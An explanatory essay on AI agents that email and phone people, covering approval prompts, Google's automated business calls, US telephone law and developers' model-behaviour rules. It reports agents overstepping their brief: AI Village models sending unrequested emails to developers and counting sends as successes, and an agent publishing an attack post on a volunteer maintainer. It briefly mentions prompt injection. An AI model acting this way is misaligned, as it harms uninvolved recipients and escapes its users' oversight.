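OpenAI tested how often Operator, its first browser agent, asked the user for confirmation when it should have. Across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, including sending emails, it did so in an average of 92% of cases. OpenAI published the results in January 2025 in Operator's system card, a report on the product's risks and safety tests.

Asking for approval 92% of the time is a good result for a user who sends a few emails a week, but at the same rate a company that sends thousands would have about 80 in every 1,000 go out without anyone being asked. The 92% is an average over all 20 categories, so the rate for emails alone may have been higher or lower. It also doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its users would soon stop reading the questions.

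OpenAI had also tested an earlier version of Operator without these safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, including an email to the wrong person. Confirmation is a good way to catch such a mistake because the user can see the wrong name before the email goes out.

These figures come from the developer's own tests of a product it has since withdrawn, so they are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Google has published less evidence on this point. For its first dedicated computer-use model, it relied partly on safety evaluations of the more general Gemini 2.5 Pro and also did further testing, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*. Google later built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash but published no updated benchmark scores for that capability, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*. A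 business that wants to know how often its agent will ask for approval before sending a message may have to run its own test.

Such a test should also measure what users do when the agent asks for approval. Some evidence comes from programming, where Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying some attention. But interrupting an email agent offers less protection, because the user can't take back sent emails the way a programmer can undo changes to a file.

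### Whom the pause protects

Confirmation does help recipients when the user also wants to avoid the mistake. The student in Lyon would probably delete the sentence about reading the professor's book "with great admiration" if she saw it. Confirmation can also defeat prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a website or in an email trick an agent into doing something its user doesn't want. A user who sees that his agent is about to forward his private emails to a stranger will presumably refuse.

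Asking for the user's approval can stop an agent from sending a message the user didn't intend, but it doesn't protect a recipient the user intends to pester. The tenant in Leeds wants to email his landlord every day, so when the agent asks whether it should send another reminder, he says yes, and the landlord is no better off than if the agent had never asked.

A defender of confirmation could reply that the effort of approving messages discourages users from letting an agent send too many. If the passenger in the train-refund test had needed to approve each of Grok's 187 messages, she would have faced about twelve requests a day and probably told the agent to stop long before the end. Much of the annoyance that agents cause may come from users like her, who don't want to harass anyone but aren't watching what the agent sends.

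Requiring the user to approve each message discourages bulk messaging more than repeated messages to one person, although the repeated messages can do more harm to the recipient. If each approval takes ten seconds, the Texas company needs more than an hour to approve 400 pitches. The tenant needs only ten seconds a day, far less than he would need to write the email himself.

Approval also leaves evidence of what the user knew. A tenant who clicked "Allow" forty times would struggle to convince a Californian court that he didn't know about the emails, and an English court would have little trouble deciding what he ought to have known. But the landlord can't see this evidence and may have to go to court to get it, and it may be incomplete. Google recommends that developers log every action their agents take, but only as good practice. According to OpenAI, a company's compliance logs for the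 withdrawn ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

Both replies get weaker if the user can approve many messages at once. Approving emails to 400 dentists takes the Texas company one click, the same as approving a single email, and nobody can be sure that the person clicking read any of the pitches. Still, batch approval isn't always worse for recipients. A careless user would learn more from one prompt reading "Send this to 400 people, 12 of whom have asked you to stop?" than from 400 separate prompts he had stopped reading.

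Standing approval removes almost all the effort of approving messages. If the tenant chooses "Always allow sending to this chat", he decides once, perhaps in the first week, when a reminder was reasonable, and the agent can rely on that decision for months. There is then a record that he chose not to be asked, which might count against him in a dispute but doesn't make him reconsider after the landlord writes "Stop writing to me."

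Scheduled tasks raise the same problem. The old ChatGPT agent let users repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly. Each run counted towards a monthly limit, which on the Plus plan was 40 requests, enough for one daily task but not two. If a scheduled agent has to wait for approval before each email, the user must decide every time whether to send it. Without that step, the user approves all the later emails in advance by setting up the schedule.

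A developer could keep most of the convenience of standing approval by making it expire. The tenant's approval might cover three reminders to his landlord, and end immediately if she asked the agent to stop or blocked his address. The agent would then have to show him her reply and ask whether he still wanted to write. This wouldn't stop a determined harasser, who could still say yes, but he would have to see her refusal first.

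## Calling agents: hours, limits and opt-outs

A phone call interrupts the person who answers and may keep other customers from getting through, while an email can wait until the recipient has time to read it. Google wrote its help pages on automated calls for the businesses that receive them, and the pages explain how to refuse further calls. The approval prompts in email agents don't give recipients a way to refuse further emails.

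### From the request to the summary

Suppose a driver in Ohio wants to compare local tyre prices. She searches for garages on Google, chooses "Have AI check pricing", and enters details such as the tyre size and when she wants it fitted. Google's AI calls several garages and sends her the answers by text, email or both. Thubron's *Hate calling businesses?* describes these steps for local services, and Google (2025) gives much the same instructions for finding products in shops.

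The summary usually arrives within about 30 minutes, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant*. Google calls only businesses that appear in the local search results and match the customer's criteria. The driver answers a few questions at the start, and Google then decides which garages to call without her approving each call.

### Google's rules and the missing numbers

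In its help page for businesses, Google says it is "committed to minimising disruption to your business". The page contains these rules:

| Subject | Google's rule | What Google leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposes | It calls for five listed reasons | Whether other kinds of call are possible |
| Repeated calls | It "limits the number of calls for the same info" | The number, and what counts as the same information |
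| Hours | It avoids "late night or early morning hours" | The exact times |
| Recording | It monitors and records calls for quality assurance | How long it keeps the recordings |
| Opt-out | A business can tell the caller or change a setting | How soon the calls stop |
| Complaints | A business can fill in a form | When Google will reply, and what it may do |
| Places | No customer-request calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska | Why it excludes these states |

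None of the limits on calls is numerical, but the list of purposes is more precise. Google says it will call only to book an appointment, check a restaurant's wait time, confirm prices and availability, check opening hours, or check the stock of items in demand. A call to sell advertising to the garage would break this rule. But the list is incomplete, because the same page has instructions for opting out of calls that map a business's phone tree, the menu where callers press one for sales and two for repairs.

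The limit on repeated calls seems to be fairly new. An unofficial copy of Google's help page from August 2025 has the rule about hours but not this limit. The American version of the page included the limit by April 2026. Google doesn't say whether one driver asking if a garage has a certain tyre and another asking what it costs would count as one question or two. It also doesn't say how soon it may ask again, though an answer about stock can be out of date within hours.

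Google could easily make the rule about hours more exact. It already shows opening hours for many businesses, so it could promise to call only during those hours unless it needs to check them. The current rule should prevent a call at 3 a.m., but not a call to a busy restaurant at 12:30 p.m.

Recording mainly affects the person who answers the phone. Google's published sample greetings for earlier automated calls include the words "this call is recorded". A mechanic who doesn't want Google to record her voice can hang up, but her employer may then lose a customer.

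The opt-out is the most useful rule for the garage. Anyone who answers can say "Please stop calling my business", or the owner can turn the calls off in the garage's Business Profile, the listing it manages on Google. Either opt-out applies to all the calls Google makes on behalf of any customer, so the garage doesn't have to refuse each driver separately. The developers' harassment clauses give recipients no comparable opt-out.

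Google warns that a business that opts out may still get occasional manual calls to confirm its details. To stop calls about its phone tree, the business has to leave a voicemail at a separate number. A separate setting controls the automated calls and texts Google uses to check business information for its listings, so a garage can refuse Google's questions about its opening hours but still take enquiries from drivers. Google doesn't offer a setting to limit calls to, say, five a day or quiet mornings.

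A garage that opts out may also lose business. Customers see a comparison of the firms that answered, and Retail Insider reports that a firm that was left out usually can't find out why. Even a garage that answers may be at a disadvantage if the receptionist says she has to ask the owner about the price, because the summary will include her vague reply. A small garage with nobody free to answer the phone has the best reason to refuse the calls, but it may also be the least able to bear the loss of business.

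The exclusion of five states is the only part of the rules that a business can check exactly. A garage in Nebraska, for example, shouldn't get any calls on behalf of customers. Google doesn't explain the exclusions, and its page about calls to confirm business details doesn't mention them.

Google also limits how many calls each customer can request. Thubron reports that Google hasn't specified the number and that subscribers to its paid AI plans get "higher limits". When Google tested the feature in January 2025, it could put requests on a waiting list if demand was too high, according to Tom's Guide's *Hate phone calls?*. These limits may spare some garages a few calls, but customers can request more by paying Google, which doesn't share that money with the garages.

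### From Duplex to Ask Maps

In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, the forerunner of this feature, by having it phone a hair salon. Duplex said "umm" and "ah" to sound more human. After critics objected to the deception, Google made Duplex identify itself, according to Thubron.

The introductions have since become more informative and can now name the customer. In Google's older sample greetings, the caller said it was an automated service from Google and explained why it was calling. In September 2026, Google began testing Call for Me, in which its assistant Gemini calls businesses from the user's phone. Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026) quotes the greeting in Google's example: "Hi, I'm Gemini, an AI assistant calling on behalf of Kristine M."

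Businesses have complained about the opt-out almost from the start. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (February 2019) reported that Google had apparently turned the calls on by default for old and new listings. Consultants who manage listings for local businesses were annoyed that owners had to opt out of calls they had never requested.

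Nine days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses After Opting Out* (2019) quoted one of these consultants, Carolyn Hajnasiewicz, who said she had turned the calls off for about 200 locations and later found them all back on. This is one person's account from seven years ago, so it is weak evidence of how well the setting works now, but an owner who relies on it might want to check it occasionally.

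Google's case for enrolling businesses by default is that businesses want customers to phone them. In its older guidance, Google says it calls only businesses with public numbers meant for calls from the general public. If Google had waited for each garage to sign up, many owners would never have heard of the feature, and customers would have had few prices to compare. But most owners published their numbers before they could have expected calls from software, and convenience for customers is not a reason to assume that owners agree.

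The number of businesses that might get these calls has grown quickly. The 2025 test covered auto shops and nail salons. In May 2026, Google said it would add categories such as home repair, beauty and pet care across the United States that summer. On 16 November it announced that Ask Maps, the Google Maps chatbot, could phone businesses to book appointments, initially only in the United States (Engadget, *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them*).

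Southern (2026), in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*, looked at what these calls mean for business owners. Turning off customer enquiries should also stop calls from Ask Maps, because Google's help page covers requests made through "Google Search or Maps", though the page doesn't name the chatbot.

A day after the Ask Maps announcement, Google said that Gemini could now make calls, among other tasks. The tasks feature is free and is rolling out in six countries, including Japan and India, according to Rosenberg's *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (2026).

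### Two hundred calls about one tyre

Suppose a city has 20 garages, and 200 drivers need the same kind of tyre on the same day. If each driver phones three garages, the average garage gets 30 calls and sells ten tyres. If each driver has an AI agent, another call takes her no effort, so she tells the agent to try all 20 garages. The average garage then gets 200 calls and still sells ten tyres.

If each call lasts two minutes, the 30 calls take an hour and the 200 calls take six hours and 40 minutes. Software making 200 calls to ask about tyre prices would occupy a garage's only phone line for about three-quarters of a nine-hour day, and a driver whose brakes have failed might not be able to get through.

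Suppose 200 drivers each have an AI agent call the same garage. Each agent calls once, politely and at a reasonable hour, says that it is an AI and gives its user's name. No driver has harassed anyone, and each driver's one call is far below the seven a week that US law generally allows a debt collector. The calls probably aren't spam either, because the garage advertises its number to people who need tyres.

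A usage policy can't do much about this because the developer applies it to each user separately. No driver knows how many others are calling, and no driver's call would be a problem on its own. A rule that each user may call a garage only once a week wouldn't prevent any of the 200 calls.

A limit on how many garages each user may contact would help more. If every agent could call only five, the average garage would get 50 calls. But if the number of drivers rose from 200 to 800, the average garage would get 200 calls again, even though every driver kept to the limit, so somebody has to count the calls each garage receives to protect it reliably.

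A single calling service could do this. If all 200 drivers used the same service, it could call the garage once, ask for the price and give everyone the answer. Even if it called every two hours to check that the tyre was still in stock, it would make only five calls in a nine-hour day, which would take ten minutes. Booking separate appointments for the ten drivers who chose the garage, at three minutes each, would add half an hour. The garage would spend 40 minutes on the phone instead of 400.

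Google hasn't explained how it limits calls "for the same info", but reusing an earlier answer would be an obvious method, since it already keeps some of what businesses tell it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profiles New Collected Info (Visuals)* describes a tab where owners can see what Google collected from recent calls and delete individual details from Search and Maps.

Sharing one answer also spreads mistakes. If the service transcribes the mechanic's "$119" as "$190", it gives all 200 drivers the wrong price, and the garage may sell nothing that day without the owner knowing why. With 200 separate calls, the same mistake would mislead only one driver. The owner could find the error if she thought to check her Business Profile.

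Separate agents also make it harder for the garage to refuse. If the mechanic asks the first agent not to call again, the request doesn't reach the other 199. If the drivers were instead divided among five services, and each service shared answers among its drivers and kept a list of refusals, the garage would get five enquiries and have to refuse five times. It would have to refuse only once if the services shared a list, but they would need to agree on one first.

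The effort of phoning used to keep the number of calls roughly in line with the number of sales, even though people have always been free to phone a garage without asking how many others were doing so. With agents calling, the garage in this example goes from three calls per tyre sold to 20. Restricting agents in this way might still seem unfair, since the calls come from real customers and some garages will be glad to have them.

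The garage could also use its own AI to answer the phone. Rosenberg, a consultant who offers an AI receptionist, has an interest in this solution, but it might work well for a busy garage because the mechanics could keep working while the AI took calls. The garage would still have to pay for the software to handle extra calls from people whose own AI makes calling easy.

Google now offers both kinds of calling. Its Search feature can count all the calls it makes to one garage, whereas Call for Me dials from the user's own phone and number, as NDTV Profit's *Google Tests 'Call For Me', Letting Gemini AI Make Phone Calls* explains. This lets the user listen to the call and take over at any point. But the garage sees an ordinary customer's number instead of one of the designated numbers Google has used for its automated calls. It isn't clear whether the limit on repeated calls applies, or whether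 a mechanic who tells Gemini to stop calling is opting out of all of Google's calls or only that user's.

Call for Me is currently open only to some American owners of a Pixel 11 phone who pay for Gemini and have joined a test version of Google's phone app, according to *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026). If similar features become standard on phones, the situation with 200 separate agents will be much more likely.

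### What other companies publish

Meta's Muse, a personal agent released in September 2026, can also phone American businesses to book haircuts or get quotes. According to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse's phone calls?*, one Meta employee said his insurance company "keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". People can evidently refuse AI calls without an opt-out system by hanging up, but they have to do so each time.

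Meta then tested using human contractors for some of the calls. It enabled this for half its employees, and some tests suggested that people could complete 95% to 98% of calls, more than the AI did. Employees worried that the contractors would hear private information, and Meta withdrew the feature. The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* quotes a spokesman who promised to release it only "with the proper disclosures". He didn't say what Meta would disclose, or whether it would tell the businesses as well as the users.

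More businesses might stay on the line if Muse called only when a person had a definite request and got to the point quickly.

OpenAI supplies voice models to companies that build calling agents. In August 2025 it let its Realtime API connect directly to the phone network. The announcement repeated OpenAI's existing rules on disclosure, spam and deception, but didn't set calling hours, a maximum number of calls or an opt-out procedure. The app companies would be better placed to enforce such limits, because OpenAI may not know that 200 calls from different apps are going to the same garage. However, each company would see only its own calls.

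Amazon took a different approach in the example it gave when introducing its assistant Alexa+ in February 2025. Alexa+ arranges an oven repair through Thumbtack, a website for hiring tradespeople. Repairers who join have agreed to receive requests and can read them after finishing a job. This avoids much of the problem with phone calls, but only for businesses that have joined the site. The example doesn't cover what limits would apply if Alexa+ phoned a garage.

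Companies that carry phone calls are often more explicit about consent. Twilio supplies phone numbers and connections to many businesses that build calling agents. In 2025, its acceptable use policy banned "unsolicited, unwanted, or harassing communications." The ban expressly included phone calls and wasn't limited to advertising.

The word "unwanted" helps the garage. An agent's first call about a tyre may be welcome, but another call after the mechanic has asked it to stop is clearly unwanted. A business that uses Twilio to sell by phone must also follow the law on do-not-call lists, which sets out in more detail what must happen after a refusal.

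### What US telephone law requires

The main federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. A few weeks earlier, calls imitating President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary, but the ruling applies to all kinds of AI voice calls.

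The ruling took effect immediately, but in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts aren't bound by the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA when one party sues another. They must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Most judges would probably still agree with the FCC that AI voices are "artificial", since it's hard to see what the word would mean if it excluded a voice produced by a computer.

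The TCPA has no minimum number of calls, so it can apply to a single call from a personal agent. It generally forbids artificial-voice calls to any mobile number without the prior express consent of the person called. It has a similar rule for residential landlines, with more exceptions, but not for ordinary business landlines. Under this part of the law, an agent may call a large garage's landline without consent, but it may need consent to call a mechanic who runs his business from a mobile phone. A driver or her agent often can't tell whether a number is a mobile or a landline.

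The mechanic may already have consented by advertising his number. In 1992 the FCC said that people who knowingly give out their numbers have in effect agreed to be called on them, unless they say otherwise. This supports letting an agent call about a tyre, because the mechanic published his number so that people would call about such work. It is less certain that he agreed to an artificial voice, especially if he published the number years before such agents existed. Google turned the calls on by default, but that is weak evidence of his consent because he may never have seen the setting.

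People can also withdraw their consent. Under an FCC rule that took effect in April 2025, they can do so in any reasonable way, and the caller must comply within ten business days. A mechanic who says "Please stop calling my business" has surely made a clear request. Google's help page sets no deadline for honoring it, but the ten-business-day limit applies if the TCPA applies to the call.

FCC rules also require callers who use an artificial voice to state at the beginning of the message who is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number during or after the message, so that the person called knows whom to complain to.

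The stricter rules on selling by phone supply many of the figures missing from Google's page. Telemarketers may not call residential customers before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., and they must generally avoid numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry. If someone asks a seller to stop calling, the seller must add them to its own list and honour the request for five years. These rules mostly protect consumers at home, not businesses, and they cover attempts to sell something, not a driver's attempt to buy a tyre. Google could still adopt the same hours voluntarily so that garages know what "early morning" means.

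The TCPA lets someone who receives an unlawful artificial-voice call sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. The CAN-SPAM Act doesn't give recipients of unlawful marketing emails a right to sue. The recipient of a call must first work out who made it. Since 2015, the FCC has looked at who took the steps needed to place the call and how closely anyone else was involved. With Google's Search feature, Google selects the garages and makes the calls, so it is a plausible defendant. With Call for Me, the user decides what to ask for and the call comes from their phone, so they might be responsible even if they don't know about the TCPA.

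If one company makes 200 calls to a mechanic's mobile without valid consent, he could claim at least $100,000 from it. If 200 drivers make one call each, he would have to find each driver and sue for $500, which he is very unlikely to do.

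## When the agent itself decides to contact a stranger

Usage policies restrict what users may do, which makes sense when the user chose the action. The Texas company decided to email 400 dentists, so it can be held responsible for the emails. But a user may give an agent only a broad goal, and the agent may contact strangers to achieve it. In that case, no person has chosen the recipients or read the messages.

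### The thank-you emails

Sage, an American non-profit, runs a public experiment called AI Village, in which AI models from several developers share a group chat and each have a computer and an email account. On 22 December 2025, the project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, gave ten agents the week's goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), which reproduces his message. Binksmith didn't mention email, but several agents decided almost at once to send thank-you emails.

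| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 22 December | Claude Opus 4.5 sends 11 thank-you emails to software developers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sends 24 |
| 23 December | Opus sends 12 more, and a Claude Sonnet model sends 14 to people who blog about crafts |
| 24 December | Haiku writes to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, among others, and the running total reaches 118 acts |
| 25 December | Opus writes to Rob Pike, and the total reaches 157 acts |
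| 26 December | Binksmith bans unsolicited emails |

These figures are approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative they come from, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. The narrative gives a total of 157 acts but also describes "hundreds" of emails.

The agents also counted the emails they had sent rather than the ones people appreciated. They checked that each message had reached the "Sent" folder, but the narrative includes only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. GPT-5.2 told The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills, "No reply needed", which was considerate, but the email could hardly count towards the goal without a reply.

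In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's logs to work out how Pike got the email. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus reported that it had found Pike's address in the public data of a code change. It typed a subject line and six paragraphs about his career, and at 18:43 it reported that it had sent the email. Pike was the third recipient that day, after Anders Hejlsberg, a programmer at Microsoft, and Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language. Opus immediately began looking for a fourth recipient.

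Pike complained angrily in public, while two other programmers complained to the agents. Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked the agent to confirm that it had raised this with the whole village. Van Rossum replied only "Stop." According to the narrative, Opus found both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but according to the logs, it didn't write to van Rossum until 18:28. It probably found them a day later, because one of the agents remarked that the complaints supported Binksmith's new policy.

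### What the organisers knew and changed

Replying to Willison, Binksmith said that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so his team hadn't really considered what to do about it. But the team had already published a blog post on 21 November about roughly 300 emails that Claude agents had sent to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so the emails presumably never reached many of the intended recipients.

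Binksmith accepted that he should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner. He also thought the thank-you emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith defended the experiment as a valuable way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That is a fair reason to run it, but Pike and the others hadn't volunteered to take part.

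On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and added a similar instruction to their prompt. They stopped sending such emails and began preparing contributions to open-source software instead. Thirty-seven minutes after the first ban, he also banned code contributions and comments on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. An unrequested contribution can take a volunteer much longer to deal with than a thank-you email, so the agents had followed the new rule without applying the reason for it.

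An agent with a browser could register for a free email account even if its existing one were taken away. Willison realised this after first thinking that removing the agents' accounts would be safer than giving them another instruction.

### Which rule did the emails break?

Claude models sent most of the emails and GPT-5.2 sent some, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are the most relevant, and both banned spam at the time. The emails were unsolicited and numerous, so they might meet Amazon's definition of spam. Under Spamhaus's test, the email to Pike would probably not be spam, because its six paragraphs about his inventions would make no sense to anyone else. Abramov called the emails spam, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a definition that would settle whether they were.

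Anthropic's ban on collecting "non-public contact details" without permission may also apply. AI Digest notes that the agents' search technique revealed addresses that people had hidden on their GitHub profiles. A programmer who hides an address there presumably doesn't want strangers to use it. But the addresses were also in data that anyone could read, so Sage could argue that they were public.

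The other rules don't prohibit the email Pike received. One polite email isn't harassment, and this one was signed as Claude and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. The notice also said that conversations with the agent were public by default, so anyone who wrote back to complain risked having the complaint published.

Anthropic's current policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, so if the emails were spam, Sage, as the user, is the obvious party to hold responsible. Sage never asked for emails, but it gave the agents accounts, asked for as many acts as possible, and knew from November what they might do. The clause doesn't mention excuses, so it would apply equally to someone who told a new agent to "do something nice for people this week" and had no such warning, even though that person would have a much better excuse.

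If the emails weren't spam, nobody may have broken a rule, even though many people received messages they hadn't asked for. Some people still blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because the emails were signed with the name of its model.

### An attack on a volunteer

The second case did much more harm to the person concerned. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting tool, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Willison (2026) reports that the agent also replied to the rejection with a link to the post.

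The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh quotes him as saying he set up the agent as a "social experiment" to contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, and he switched it between models from several companies. When it told him that someone had commented on its work, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he hadn't ordered the attack or read it before publication.

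In his statement he wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the rest of the statement suggests that he left out the word "not". Nobody has been able to check his account against full logs of the agent's activity. The Decoder reports that he apologised "if this 'experiment' personally harmed" Shambaugh, but he didn't explain why he had kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

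Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted without an order, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an AI. He bases these personal estimates on timing. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology by the agent all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand.

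The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator said he didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. A user may therefore be responsible for instructions they didn't write.

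The usage policies are easier to apply here than to the thank-you emails, because a post meant to shame a named person is the sort of content their harassment and defamation rules cover. It is harder to tell which developer's policy applies, because the operator hasn't said which model wrote the post. If he is telling the truth, his offence was letting an agent decide what to publish, and the policies contain much less about that than about a user who orders an attack.

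In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that test agents had pressured a real open-source maintainer using false identities.

### How often agents act on their own

Most agents may act on their own much less than these do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts and let twenty researchers try for two weeks to make them misbehave. The agents very rarely used the tools for acting on their own initiative. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to work independently.

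One agent's owner told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly answered messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when it should stop. A person would have understood that one reply was enough. Over several days, the owner revised the instruction, first telling the agent to devise a way to track its replies and finally limiting it to unread messages.

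Shapira and colleagues looked for failures without trying to measure how common they were, so their study can't show how often agents bother outsiders. But it suggests that an agent's goal matters a great deal. An agent that only has to answer its mail has no need to find new people to write to, whereas the agents in AI Village had a week to perform as many acts of kindness as possible.

### What OpenAI tells its models

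Since usage policies bind only users, any rule for the agent itself has to come from its owner or from a model-behaviour document. The 27 October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains two relevant principles, which OpenAI added in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT agent. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 18 August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to either principle.

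The first principle requires the agent to stay within a "mutually understood scope of autonomy". This scope covers the intermediate goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and the points at which the agent must ask. The agent may not exceed it even if that seems to be in the user's interest. The second principle requires the agent to minimise side effects, and OpenAI lists "Sending emails" as an example. The agent should prefer methods that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users", so OpenAI expects it to take account of people like Pike.

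Both are root-level principles, so neither a user nor a business building on the model can override them. But the user helps set the scope, and an agent could reasonably have read Binksmith's message as permission to write to a lot of people. The emails weren't obviously a side effect either, since the agents sent them to try to reach the goal. OpenAI also wants each action to be "proportionate to the established objectives", but 157 isn't disproportionate if the objective is as many acts of kindness as possible.

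OpenAI comes closest to addressing this problem in an example about a user having difficulties with a colleague or other peer. The agent may suggest ways to approach this person, but "in no circumstances should it go off and autonomously message the peer". The same passage forbids the agent from taking direct action to benefit humanity unless explicitly told to. In AI Village, somebody had given the agents that instruction, so neither rule clearly applies.

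A cautious agent would still have had good reason to ask first. OpenAI wants models to avoid surprising users with actions they might not have intended, and to be careful when the user's wishes are unclear. In its example, an agent arranging a business trip to London lists the flights, the hotel and a budget of $4,000 before booking anything. The agents in AI Village could similarly have sent Binksmith a short message to tell him they planned to email some 150 strangers and ask whether he had intended that.

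He might well have said yes. He already knew that the agents emailed people, and he changed the rule only after the reaction was worse than his team expected. The Model Spec is better at preventing contact the user doesn't want than contact only the recipient objects to. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026, a month after the thank-you emails. The constitution says Claude should care about the wellbeing of people other than its "principals", who are those whose instructions it follows, such as the user. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

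This would help the landlord in Leeds, who is already in a dispute with the agent's user. It would help Pike less, because he had nothing to do with the agents until one of them wrote to him, and an agent can be considerate in an email that it shouldn't have sent.

Another part of the constitution fits Pike's case better. Anthropic wants Claude to "hold uninstructed behavior to a higher standard than instructed behavior", much as people blame a financial adviser more for a bad investment the client never requested. Binksmith asked for kindness, but the agents decided to send emails and Opus chose Pike as a recipient. Under this principle, Opus should have needed a better reason to write to Pike than if Binksmith had named him.

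However, Claude would first have to recognise that the email might be unwelcome. Most people like getting a thank-you letter, partly because someone made the effort to write it. Willison argued that thanks from an AI can't feel meaningful, and a model that learned about gratitude from letters between people could easily overlook this. Anthropic also encourages Claude to think of its choices as policies, because it deals with so many people. One thank-you email to Pike seems harmless, but if every copy of Claude sent him one, his email address would soon become unusable.

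Both companies tell their models not to take orders from outsiders. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to text that arrives through a tool, such as an incoming email, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions from people who aren't its principals as information. This protects users from prompt injection. It also means that an agent didn't have to obey van Rossum's "Stop."

But an agent can learn from a message without obeying it. Opus could learn from Van Rossum's reply that at least one recipient found the emails disruptive, and that this act of kindness would never count towards the goal. Either document gives an agent enough reason to stop emailing him. Neither clearly requires it to stop emailing everyone else, although Abramov complained about the whole campaign.

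Google doesn't appear to publish a comparable document for Gemini. The nearest equivalent is its optional sample instruction to stop before clicking "Send". Under that instruction, a person would have had to decide whether to send Opus's message to Pike, but it doesn't require the agent to consider whether the recipient wants to hear from it.

### Should the user answer for it, or should the agent know better?

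The best argument for holding users responsible is that they can change what the agent does. Binksmith stopped the emails with a few sentences, which Pike couldn't have done. A user who expects to answer for an agent's messages also has a reason to check on it. If Binksmith had looked at the sent folders on the first evening, he would have found 35 emails from just two of the agents and could have stopped them three days before Pike got his email.

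But holding the user responsible helps the recipient only after the message has arrived, and a developer is unlikely to investigate an unwanted thank-you note. Sage was also an unusually responsive user, which published its logs, answered its critics and changed its rules within a day or so. MJ Rathbun's operator remained anonymous, and a rule that makes the user responsible does little for a recipient who can't identify the user.

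Training the agent to consider recipients could protect them before it sends anything, even if the user is careless or hiding. It might also save well-meaning users from embarrassment. Nobody at Sage wanted to make Pike angry, and an agent with better judgement would also have served the organisers better.

Such an agent might be too timid to be useful. The professor in Edinburgh may well be too busy for another email from an applicant, but the student in Lyon is entitled to send one. The landlord would rather not hear about the deposit. People often have good reasons to send messages that the recipient won't enjoy, and they wouldn't want an agent that took the recipient's side whenever they asked it to complain. The developer, not the user, would also decide how much weight the recipient's comfort deserved.

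Training isn't reliable either. The same model can behave quite differently when its personality file includes an instruction never to stand down, and an operator who dislikes how one model behaves can switch to another, perhaps one as persistent as Grok was in the train-refund test.

A reasonable compromise would depend on whose idea the contact was. If the student names the professor, or the driver asks for quotes from local garages, the agent should normally write to them. If writing to strangers is the agent's idea, the agent should describe them to its user and get approval before sending the first message. This rule would add one question during the week in AI Village and no questions in the driver's case.

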